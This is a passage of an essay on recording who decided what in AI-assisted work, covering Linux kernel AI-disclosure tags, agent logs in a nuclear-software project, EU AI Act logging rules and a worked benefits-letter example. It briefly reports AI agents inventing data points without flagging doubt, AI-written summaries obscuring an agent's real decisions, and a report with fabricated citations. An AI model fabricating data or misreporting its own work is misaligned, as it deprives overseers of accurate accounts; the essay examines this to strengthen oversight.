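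The developer Jeff Layton had proposed dropping the tag in July, arguing that not everyone used it, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody was sure why the project wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), one of the maintainers who review and accept contributions, replied in the same thread that he wanted a signal so he could review AI-assisted code accordingly. He wrote that if contributors lied when he asked them, "that's on them".

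By October, Kroah-Hartman supported removing the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Only about 10% of 18,533 changes in a forthcoming version of Linux carried the tag, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that developers should understand what they submit and that their choice of tool was irrelevant.

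Developers also had trouble agreeing on a threshold, much as copyright applicants do with "appreciable". One participant in the July thread asked how much assistance should trigger the tag, and distinguished code an AI system wrote in one go from AI-written code the contributor had carefully reviewed. Another developer, quoted by Brauner (2026) in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, thought the degree of use mattered more than a bare label. His sample labels ranged from translating the description of a change to writing the whole change for a contributor who had "no clue" what it did. Brauner wanted to let each part of the project set its own rule.

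The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still call for some disclosure. They apply when a tool created a "meaningful amount" of a contribution, such as a new function. They also call for contributors to record in the changelog (the description stored with each change) whether a tool found the problem being fixed. Finding a bug adds no expression to the code, so it would not count as authorship under copyright law.

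LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on a personal blog, quotes a news report that maintainers still want to know how contributors made their code. According to the report, they would rather read this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes, than in the changelog. LPAR objects that nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI introduced a defect. That was already hard, because most AI-assisted changes probably had no tag. But the tags contributors did add, at least in their original form, could have helped someone find other code written by the same faulty model.

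LPAR also argues that unlabelled AI code will make it impossible to enforce the copyright that Linux's open-source licence depends on. This goes too far, since programmers wrote much of the kernel before AI coding tools existed, and that code keeps its copyright. An owner who sued over newer code might have to show which parts a person wrote, and labels would help them do so.

### An author who may have written none of the code

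Idaho National Laboratory tried stricter rules, which Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*. They used AI agents to extend TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion plant. The agents helped build two validation cases, which compare the program's results with published experiments. TMAP8 follows NQA-1, a US nuclear industry quality standard that requires someone other than the originator to verify the work.

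Bhave and colleagues concluded that the human who directs the work is the author of the contribution, regardless of how much of the code an AI agent produced. They were assigning responsibility, and a copyright examiner could easily disagree. In the second case, the agent recommended simulating a thin oxide layer on tungsten as a separate region. This proved needlessly complicated, so the project switched to a continuous model. The switch was an important scientific decision, but copyright law would treat it as a choice of method.

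Making the director the author also keeps the review independent. If the agent counted as the originator, the developer who had directed it could claim to be the independent reviewer of its code. The laboratory's rule requires a second person to check the code, and another AI agent does not count. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that the Linux project has also added AI to its review process and runs several models on each submission to weed out invented problems.

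The laboratory kept full logs of the agents' sessions and linked them to the code changes, which numbered about 70 in the second case. It also wanted logs that were easy to read, but AI-written summaries of the sessions "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making in notable ways". A reader of such a summary might think the developer had chosen between two methods when the agent had discarded one unprompted. Linux may face a similar risk, because Posch reports that its developers also plan to use AI to write and edit the descriptions of changes.

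Bhave and colleagues suggest telling the agent to preserve important decisions and prompts in its summaries. But they found that agents overlooked written instructions during long sessions. For essential steps such as saving the log, they recommend a program outside the agent's control that runs automatically before each change. This could ensure that the full log exists, but not that the summary reflects it accurately.

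Full logs take up a lot of storage, so the laboratory's researchers propose keeping recent ones intact and compressing or simplifying older ones. Lossless compression would do no harm, but simplifying a log could remove the very decision an investigator is looking for years later.

### Four tests applied to one leaflet

The leaflet with the wrong dose shows how much the tests differ. The table applies each test loosely, as if the test covered both the leaflet and the drug described in it.

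| Test | Question | Person it might identify |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Who determined the expression? | The illustrator who redrew the pictures |
| Patent | Who conceived the invention? | The researcher who devised the treatment |
| Medical journal | Who contributed substantially, approved the result and agreed to answer for it? | The doctor who drafted and approved the text |
| Linux kernel | Who submitted the work and took responsibility for it? | The manager who sent the leaflet to the printer |

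None of them identifies the editor who changed the digit, unless she also sent the leaflet to the printer. The last two do lead to someone who has agreed to answer questions and could search the drafts for her change. The person who answers for an output may not be the person who decided what went into it, so an inquiry may need to find both.

### In defence of a narrow test

Copyright has good reason to define authorship narrowly, because a narrow test stops people from claiming credit, and the power that comes with it, for things they did not shape. If asking for a picture made Owen its author, a company could request a million pictures and threaten anyone who later drew something similar. The test also has wide support among people who commented on the U.S. Copyright Office's inquiry into AI. About half of the more than 10,000 comments addressed what copyright should protect, and the vast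 majority of those commenters thought existing law was adequate and agreed that material generated wholly by AI should have no copyright.

The same rule would be useful in a provenance log. An agency should not describe a letter as "written by our staff" only because a clerk approved it, just as Jason Allen could not become the author of an image by accepting it.

People usually want credit and try to avoid blame. A narrow test of authorship makes it harder for an artist to exaggerate her part in a picture, but it helps an official facing a complaint to play down his. If he is asked whether he is the author of a letter, he can answer "I didn't write it", but that doesn't tell a tenant why he let the letter go out.

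### Blame without control

A rule that makes the submitter responsible for everything can have the opposite fault of naming someone who had little chance of preventing the mistake. The TMAP8 project shows how hard some AI errors are to catch. In the first validation case, the agent left out a term for the tritium that escapes as radiation damage in the material heals. The term was also missing from the experimental paper the agent was working from. Without it, the model overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. Automated checks alone did not find the error; it took human review and extensive testing.

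In the second case, the agent had to read measurements off a published graph. It ignored some data points and made up others, and it expressed no doubt about its accuracy. Someone eventually had to do the job by hand.

The agents also made the work much faster. A developer with limited knowledge of the physical model finished a validation case with an agent in about six hours, while a similar case had previously taken an experienced contributor four or five days. Bhave and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled comparison. They also found that review took more effort as the agents produced more material. A named author may therefore have more to check, less time to check it, and less expertise than the person who would once have written it.

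It still seems fair to hold the TMAP8 developers responsible. They chose to use an agent, could compare its results with an experiment, and could throw its work away. A contributor to Linux can likewise decline to submit code she does not understand, although an employer may press her to submit it. Being responsible for the whole contribution gives these people a strong reason to check it, and they would lose that reason if they could blame the machine.

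The clerk at the housing agency may have none of these powers. Suppose her manager expects her to approve 300 AI-drafted letters in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, which gives her 90 seconds for each. If she also can't open the payment data, she can't tell that a sum is wrong, however careful she is. Naming her as the person responsible would be misleading about who caused the mistake, even though she did approve the letter. It would also suit the agency, which could retrain her instead of changing the quota.

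Others are still responsible because they had the control she lacked. The manager who set the quota could have lowered it, and whoever denied her the payment data could have given her access. If she had had the data and enough time to compare the figures, she would bear much more of the blame. If the record contains only her approval, the tenant will complain to her. If it also shows who set the quota, the tenant can complain to someone with the power to change the quota.

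## What a traceability rule for deployed AI outputs would need to record

The European Union's AI Act requires some AI systems to keep automatic logs, but its logging rules require only one kind of system to record who checked its results. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain pictures and recordings to carry details of the system that generated them, but not of the person who asked for them. If an agency wrongly refused a claimant benefits, the claimant could not rely on either law to find out whose decision led to the mistake.

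### Event logs and human oversight in the EU

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, to give "a level of traceability" of how they function (artificialintelligenceact.eu). High-risk systems are those that the Act treats as a serious potential threat to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as systems that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for benefits.

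The purposes that the European Commission's *Article 12* sets out for these logs mostly concern the system. The logs should help people notice when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it in use. An agency might meet these aims with a log that showed its system produced 400 refusals on a Tuesday, but not who approved them. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The choice depends on the system's purpose and risks.

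The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. Article 14 generally forbids deployers from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

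This comes close to a traceability record because it connects identifiable people to a particular action and the data behind it. But it covers only the people who confirm a match, not those who chose the database or decided how similar two faces must be to match. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft guide to the Act, lists the identity of human overseers as a minimum requirement for every high-risk system. That overstates the law, but a deployer that followed the guide would keep a better record than the Act requires.

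Article 14 requires other high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An agency could use training certificates and an organisation chart to prove that it had done so, but an inspector would still not know whether anyone had looked at a particular letter.

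Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for an appeal. If a claimant is refused in January, asks the agency to reconsider and appeals in August, an agency that kept its logs for only six months will have deleted the logs from January.

None of these duties applies yet, because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses in fields such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as toys. The 2027 date applies to benefits systems.

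### When human review removes the AI label

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Under one of its rules, a deployer that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose AI's role. The rule exempts text that a human has reviewed or exercised editorial control over, provided a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The exemption gives deployers a reason to exaggerate how carefully someone read the text, much as copyright gives applicants a reason to exaggerate how much they wrote.

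Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50, a reviewer must deliberately examine the substance of the text, have relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and at least check the facts. An official who approves an AI-generated storm warning before it goes out can meet this standard. Spelling checks, review by another AI system and "cursory editorial approval" do not meet it, nor does correcting only the grammar of an article that AI wrote and reviewed.

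The exemption is void if an AI system substantively changes the text after the review, so a deployer that relies on it needs to know exactly which version the reviewer approved. Software could store a hash of the approved text and compare it with a hash of the published text. If the two differ, someone would have to find out what changed and whether an AI system made the change.

The party with editorial responsibility can be an individual, an editorial board or a company. The European Commission wants that party's identity and contact details to be easy to find, but accepts a job function in place of a name. A reader then knows where to complain, but not who reviewed the article. According to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, employees who use AI under their employer's control are not separate deployers, so the duty to label also rests with the organisation.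 Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said on 20 July they would apply only after formal adoption, once the translations were ready. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now describes them as adopted and offers them in the EU's other languages.

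#### What the code of practice accepts as proof

The final version of a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, explains how organisations can show that they comply. According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission found the code adequate on 8 July and the European Artificial Intelligence Board agreed the next day. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*.

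According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, a signatory that claims the exemption needs documented workflows, and asserting that a review took place is not enough. Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that media companies that already follow editorial rules may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must adopt a policy for human review before publication. PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) adds that they should publicly identify whoever is responsible for the content.

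A documented workflow is better evidence than an assertion, because a regulator can compare what staff did with what the policy required. But a policy requiring an editor to read every article does not prove that she read a particular one. Much will depend on how strictly national authorities apply the standard, which Garina (2026) describes as a significant uncertainty in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*.

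Some proposed labels would let authors claim that a review took place without offering any proof. The W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group's *AI Content Disclosure for HTML*, a draft format for web pages, lets an author mark a passage "ai-assisted", which means that a human reviewed it. The optional fields cover the AI model, its provider and the prompt, but not the reviewer.

The labelling rule would not help someone who receives a letter about their own case, because the European Commission does not regard private professional correspondence as published text. An agency has no duty under this rule to label an AI-drafted refusal letter, even if no official reads it.

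### Disclosures that identify the system and not the user

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a disclosure in the images, video and audio that their systems generate. The disclosure must include, as far as is feasible and reasonable, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free tool for detecting such content, which must not reveal provenance data that could be linked to a particular user.

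The EU's code recommends that providers include similar metadata. PLMJ lists the names of the AI system and its provider, the time, the model version and the type of operation, such as removing an object. The code recommends extra metadata only if it contains no personal or commercial data.

Leaving out the user's identity is sensible for the general public. A person who makes a satirical picture of a minister should not have to embed her own name in it. However, if someone like Owen posts a fake picture of a rival taking cash, the rival can learn which system generated it but needs other evidence to find Owen. The case for anonymity is much weaker when a public agency uses AI to make a decision that affects whether someone can pay her bills. California's disclosure would not apply there anyway, because it does not cover text.

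### A letter refusing a benefit

Suppose Rosa applies to a public agency for help with her living costs. Claimants may have no more than €10,000 in savings. Rosa has €14,000 in the bank, but €6,000 of it is compensation for an injury, which staff must ignore under the agency's rules. Her countable savings are €8,000, so she qualifies.

The agency's AI system reads her file, counts the whole €14,000 and drafts a letter refusing her claim. Daniel, an official, corrects her postcode, softens the last sentence and approves the letter 40 seconds after opening it. The system made the mistake because in March Leila, a policy officer, had left the exception for compensation out of its standing instructions.

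If the agency filled in the copyright form for the letter, it would name itself as author, because Daniel is its employee, and exclude "some text generated by AI". It could claim almost nothing as new material, since Daniel's two changes are probably too slight for copyright. The table compares this entry with one designed to answer the five questions for a traceability record.

| Question | Copyright-style entry | Log entry |
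|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The agency | Leila wrote instructions version 7. Henrik, head of the benefits office, put them into use. Daniel approved the letter. |
| What did they decide? | "Minor revisions" | Leila told the system to count all bank balances. Henrik allowed officials to approve refusals without opening the evidence. Daniel corrected the postcode, reworded the last sentence and approved the refusal. |
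| Which part of the output did it affect? | "Some text generated by AI" | AI wrote all four paragraphs. Version 7 determined the savings figure in paragraph 2. Daniel edited the address and paragraph 4. |
| What evidence supports the entry? | The agency's statement | The AI draft, the approved letter, the text of version 7, the data the system read, and automatic times. Daniel opened the letter at 10:14:05 and approved it at 10:14:45. He did not open the bank statement. |
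| Who can check it? | Anyone can read the entry, but only the agency can check it | The appeal body can see everything. Rosa can see the reasons, the source of each figure and the job titles. Auditors inspect a random sample. |

An appeal body may not need either record to correct the decision in Rosa's case. It can look at her bank statement, notice the compensation and apply the rule. But she has to appeal first, and many people in her position would assume the agency had added up their savings correctly.

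From the copyright-style entry, the appeal body would learn that AI had written some of the letter, but it would have to ask the agency which part and rely on what Daniel remembered months later. With the log, it could trace the €14,000 to paragraph 2, paragraph 2 to version 7, and version 7 to Leila. It could also ask the agency to find every refusal under version 7 in which the claimant's file mentioned compensation. If there were 212, all of those claimants could have their claims reconsidered, including those who never appealed.

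The log would also stop the agency from treating the mistake as Daniel's alone. He should have noticed the compensation, but Henrik had allowed approvals without opening the evidence, and Leila's instructions would have produced the same error whoever was on duty.

The log does not show why Leila left out the exception. She may have overlooked it, or a superior may have told her it no longer applied, but the appeal body would at least know whom to ask. The timing also does not prove that Daniel ignored the evidence, since he might have seen a paper copy of the bank statement earlier that morning.

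Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, the agency will have to log the events of a system that assesses eligibility. Rosa will also have a right under Article 86 to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The general logging rule does not expressly require the names of Leila, Henrik or Daniel. If an official had already decided to refuse the claim and used AI only to word the decision, the agency could argue that the system was not high-risk.

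### What a rule could borrow from registration and what it would have to add

The first four rows of the table below describe features of copyright registration that a traceability rule could adapt. The last six cover what registration leaves out or handles in a way that would not work for deployed AI.

| Feature | Copyright registration | Traceability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Human and machine material | Separates kinds of material | Separates passages, and adds the decisions behind them |
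| Trivial uses | Exempt if too slight for copyright | Exempt if they can't affect what the reader learns, receives or has to do |
| Corrections | Keeps both the old and new entries | The same |
| Knowing falsehood | Can cost the owner the registration, or a fine | Leads to discipline or a fine, and the entry loses its weight as evidence |
| Timing | The applicant describes a finished work | Software records each act as it happens |
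| Location | Rarely stated | Identifies the paragraph, figure or region |
| Versions | The finished copy only | The draft, approved and sent texts, plus the model and instructions |
| Approvals | Not recorded | Who approved, what they could see and what they could change |
| Coverage | Voluntary | Compulsory for listed kinds of output |
| Access | A public entry with no evidence attached | Independent bodies can see the evidence |

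The exemption for trivial uses needs the most redesign. In a benefits letter, a single changed digit can cost someone a month's rent. Staff can't always foresee what a change will lead to, which weakens a test based on consequences. The rule could instead list details that are never trivial, such as sums, dates, names, eligibility, deadlines and safety instructions. Staff could then let AI correct spelling or adjust a margin without creating an entry, provided the software confirmed that none of the listed details had changed.

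Penalties would also have to work differently. Under section 411(b), an owner who knowingly misstates the facts can lose the use of her registration. The agency gets no comparable benefit from its log that could be taken away. An appeal body could instead draw an adverse inference, treating a letter with no evidence of review as one that nobody reviewed. This would give the agency a reason to keep good records, but it would also give staff a reason to invent them, so automatic evidence should carry more weight than anything an official types in afterwards.

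People have to make entries at the time because they soon forget what came from AI, as the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues showed. Entries also have to be compulsory, or many important outputs would go unrecorded. But the rule needs a limit, or every AI-drafted email would require a file. It could reasonably start with any output that decides or helps decide something about a particular person, and anything an organisation publishes that people may rely on for their health, money or legal rights. An internal meeting summary could be exempt unless an official later used it to decide a claim.

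The EU code allows limited outside scrutiny by requiring signatories to respond to justified reports that a label is missing or wrong, according to ECIJA's *The Commission publishes the Code of Good Practice on the labelling* (2026). This works for a published picture because many people can see it. A refusal letter usually has one reader, who can't compare it with letters sent to others, so an appeal body or auditor needs access to the log.

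### The cost of records at scale

Storing the records would be cheap, even for a large agency that might send a million letters a year. If the drafts, instructions and timings for each letter took up 50 kilobytes, a year's entries would fill 50 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Instructions that apply to many letters need storing only once, with a reference in each entry.

Staff time is the main expense. If officials spent two minutes describing each decision, a million letters would take more than 33,000 hours, or about a year's work for 20 people. The software should therefore record everything it can automatically. Officials would write an explanation only in unusual cases, such as when they overrule the system or approve a refusal despite a warning.

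Auditors would not have to read everything either. Suppose that 2% of entries falsely state that an official checked the evidence. The chance that a random sample of 300 letters includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998

or 99.8%. At 20 minutes a letter, the sample would take 100 hours. An auditor might still fail to recognise a false entry when she saw it, and a sample this small could easily miss a fault that affected one letter in 10,000. Complaints and appeals would have to reveal those.

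A small charity that uses AI to draft a few dozen decisions could not justify its own logging system. Munch notes that deployers' commitments under the EU code are proportionate to their size and resources, and a traceability rule could take the same approach. The charity might save each draft with the final letter and the approver's name. That would be a poor record for a large agency, but it would be enough to find a mistake among 40 letters.

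### Surveillance of staff

A log that records that Daniel approved a letter in 40 seconds also records how long he spent on every other letter that day. His manager could use it to rank staff by speed, and officials who knew this would approve letters faster, with worse results for people like Rosa. Daniel may also not want claimants to know his name.

The rule could limit who sees what. Rosa needs the reasons and a way to reach someone who can change the decision, and a job title is enough for that. The appeal body must be able to identify Daniel. His entries could carry a staff number, with the list of names held separately, and the rule could bar his manager from using the timings to set targets or judge performance. The agency would delete the entries once the time for appeals and audits had passed.

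These limits reduce the harm but do not remove it. Managers can still misuse data in ways that are hard to prove, and a record that identifies officials to an appeal body can't also be anonymous. The intrusion is easier to accept if the log also covers people with more power. Henrik's decision to let officials approve refusals without opening the evidence affected far more claimants than Daniel's 40-second approval, and a log that recorded only approvals would monitor the least powerful person most closely.

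### Trade secrets and hidden instructions

The company that supplies the AI system may not want outsiders to see how the system works, but it would not object to most of Rosa's log. The benefit rules, Leila's instructions and Daniel's approval belong to the agency, and naming a model's version reveals nothing about its design.

The supplier's hidden instructions are harder to handle. Suppose the supplier had told the system to keep letters short, and the system had dropped a sentence about the exception for compensation. An investigator would need to see that instruction. EU law already allows confidential disclosure in a related setting. According to ECIJA, providers that sign the code must give the authorities the necessary documents, but they keep their trade secret protection. An appeal body could similarly read the supplier's instructions in private.

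Private access is unfair to Rosa if the secret material decides her case, because she can't challenge material she hasn't seen. She should at least get a summary specific enough for her to answer, such as "the system left out exceptions to keep the letter short". An agency can also avoid part of the problem by buying only systems whose suppliers report every change of model or instructions and keep the old versions. An unannounced change of model could make the log wrong about which model produced the letter, the one fact that should be certain.

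### Approvals given without reading

The most serious objection is that a log can record a careless click as official evidence of human oversight. A survey of 319 knowledge workers, reported by Lee, Sarkar, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, gives some reason to worry. Across 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work, people with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, and people with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. The answers were self-reported, so the survey does not show how many errors people missed.

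Professional reviewers can miss errors. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report on the system used to penalise welfare recipients. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. An outside academic noticed the problems after the government published it. The corrected version disclosed that the firm had used generative AI. One case can't show how common such failures are, but both the firm and the department had strong reasons to check.

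Careful review can work, as it did for the AI agents' code in Idaho National Laboratory's tritium project, where reviewers could compare the results with published experiments. Daniel, by contrast, had 40 seconds to check a letter that looked like all the others.

An entry should therefore record what the reviewer did as well as that they approved the output. Rosa's letter is 400 words long and would take 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Daniel might reasonably skip paragraphs that are identical in every letter, so the 40 seconds he spent prove little on their own. Stronger evidence is that he did not open the bank statement, the only document that would have revealed the mistake.

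Officials would learn what the log measures, and could then open every document and leave it on the screen without reading it. An agency could test officials more directly by placing letters with known errors among the real ones and intercepting any that they approved. If an official caught only 10 errors out of 50, their approval would be weak evidence that a letter was correct. If most of their colleagues did no better, the agency would have to change the task, for instance by showing the source of each figure beside the draft.

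The results should also affect how the agency describes its letters. If reviewers miss four errors out of five, the agency should not tell an appeal body that a human checks every refusal. The entry could use separate terms for an official who released a letter, as Daniel did with Rosa's, one who read it, as he may have done, and one who compared it with the evidence.

### Agents whose steps nobody saw

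An AI agent might handle Rosa's claim in 30 steps, collecting documents, comparing dates and discarding duplicates before it drafts anything. At step 17, it wrongly discards the letter that proves her compensation because it looks like another letter from the same insurer. No official decided to ignore the letter or saw the agent discard it, so it is hard to say who or what the log should record as the decision-maker.

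The log should record that no person reviewed step 17. It should also record who allowed the agent to take that kind of step, what limits they set and which actions still needed approval. If Henrik authorised the agent to discard duplicates without asking, that was a human decision, since he could have required it to set them aside for an official instead. Naming Daniel only because he approved the final letter would make the record less accurate, even though it would look complete.

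Under EU guidance, according to Paul, Weiss, agents that deal directly with people must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting, even when several agents work together. A log can apply the same rule inside an organisation. If one agent instructs a second, which instructs a third, the first agent's entry should name the person who instructed it, and each later entry should name the agent that gave the instruction.

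The full 30-step record may be too long for an appeal body to read, and an AI-written summary might leave out step 17. The software could instead list every document that the agent received but did not use. Rosa's list would contain one letter from an insurer, which she would recognise immediately.

A person who authorises an agent can't foresee everything it will do. Henrik might have tested the agent on 500 old claims without seeing it discard a document that mattered. He should still answer for the decision to use it, though he would deserve much less blame than if he had tested nothing. The log should therefore include the tests he relied on, their results, and the date he saw those results.
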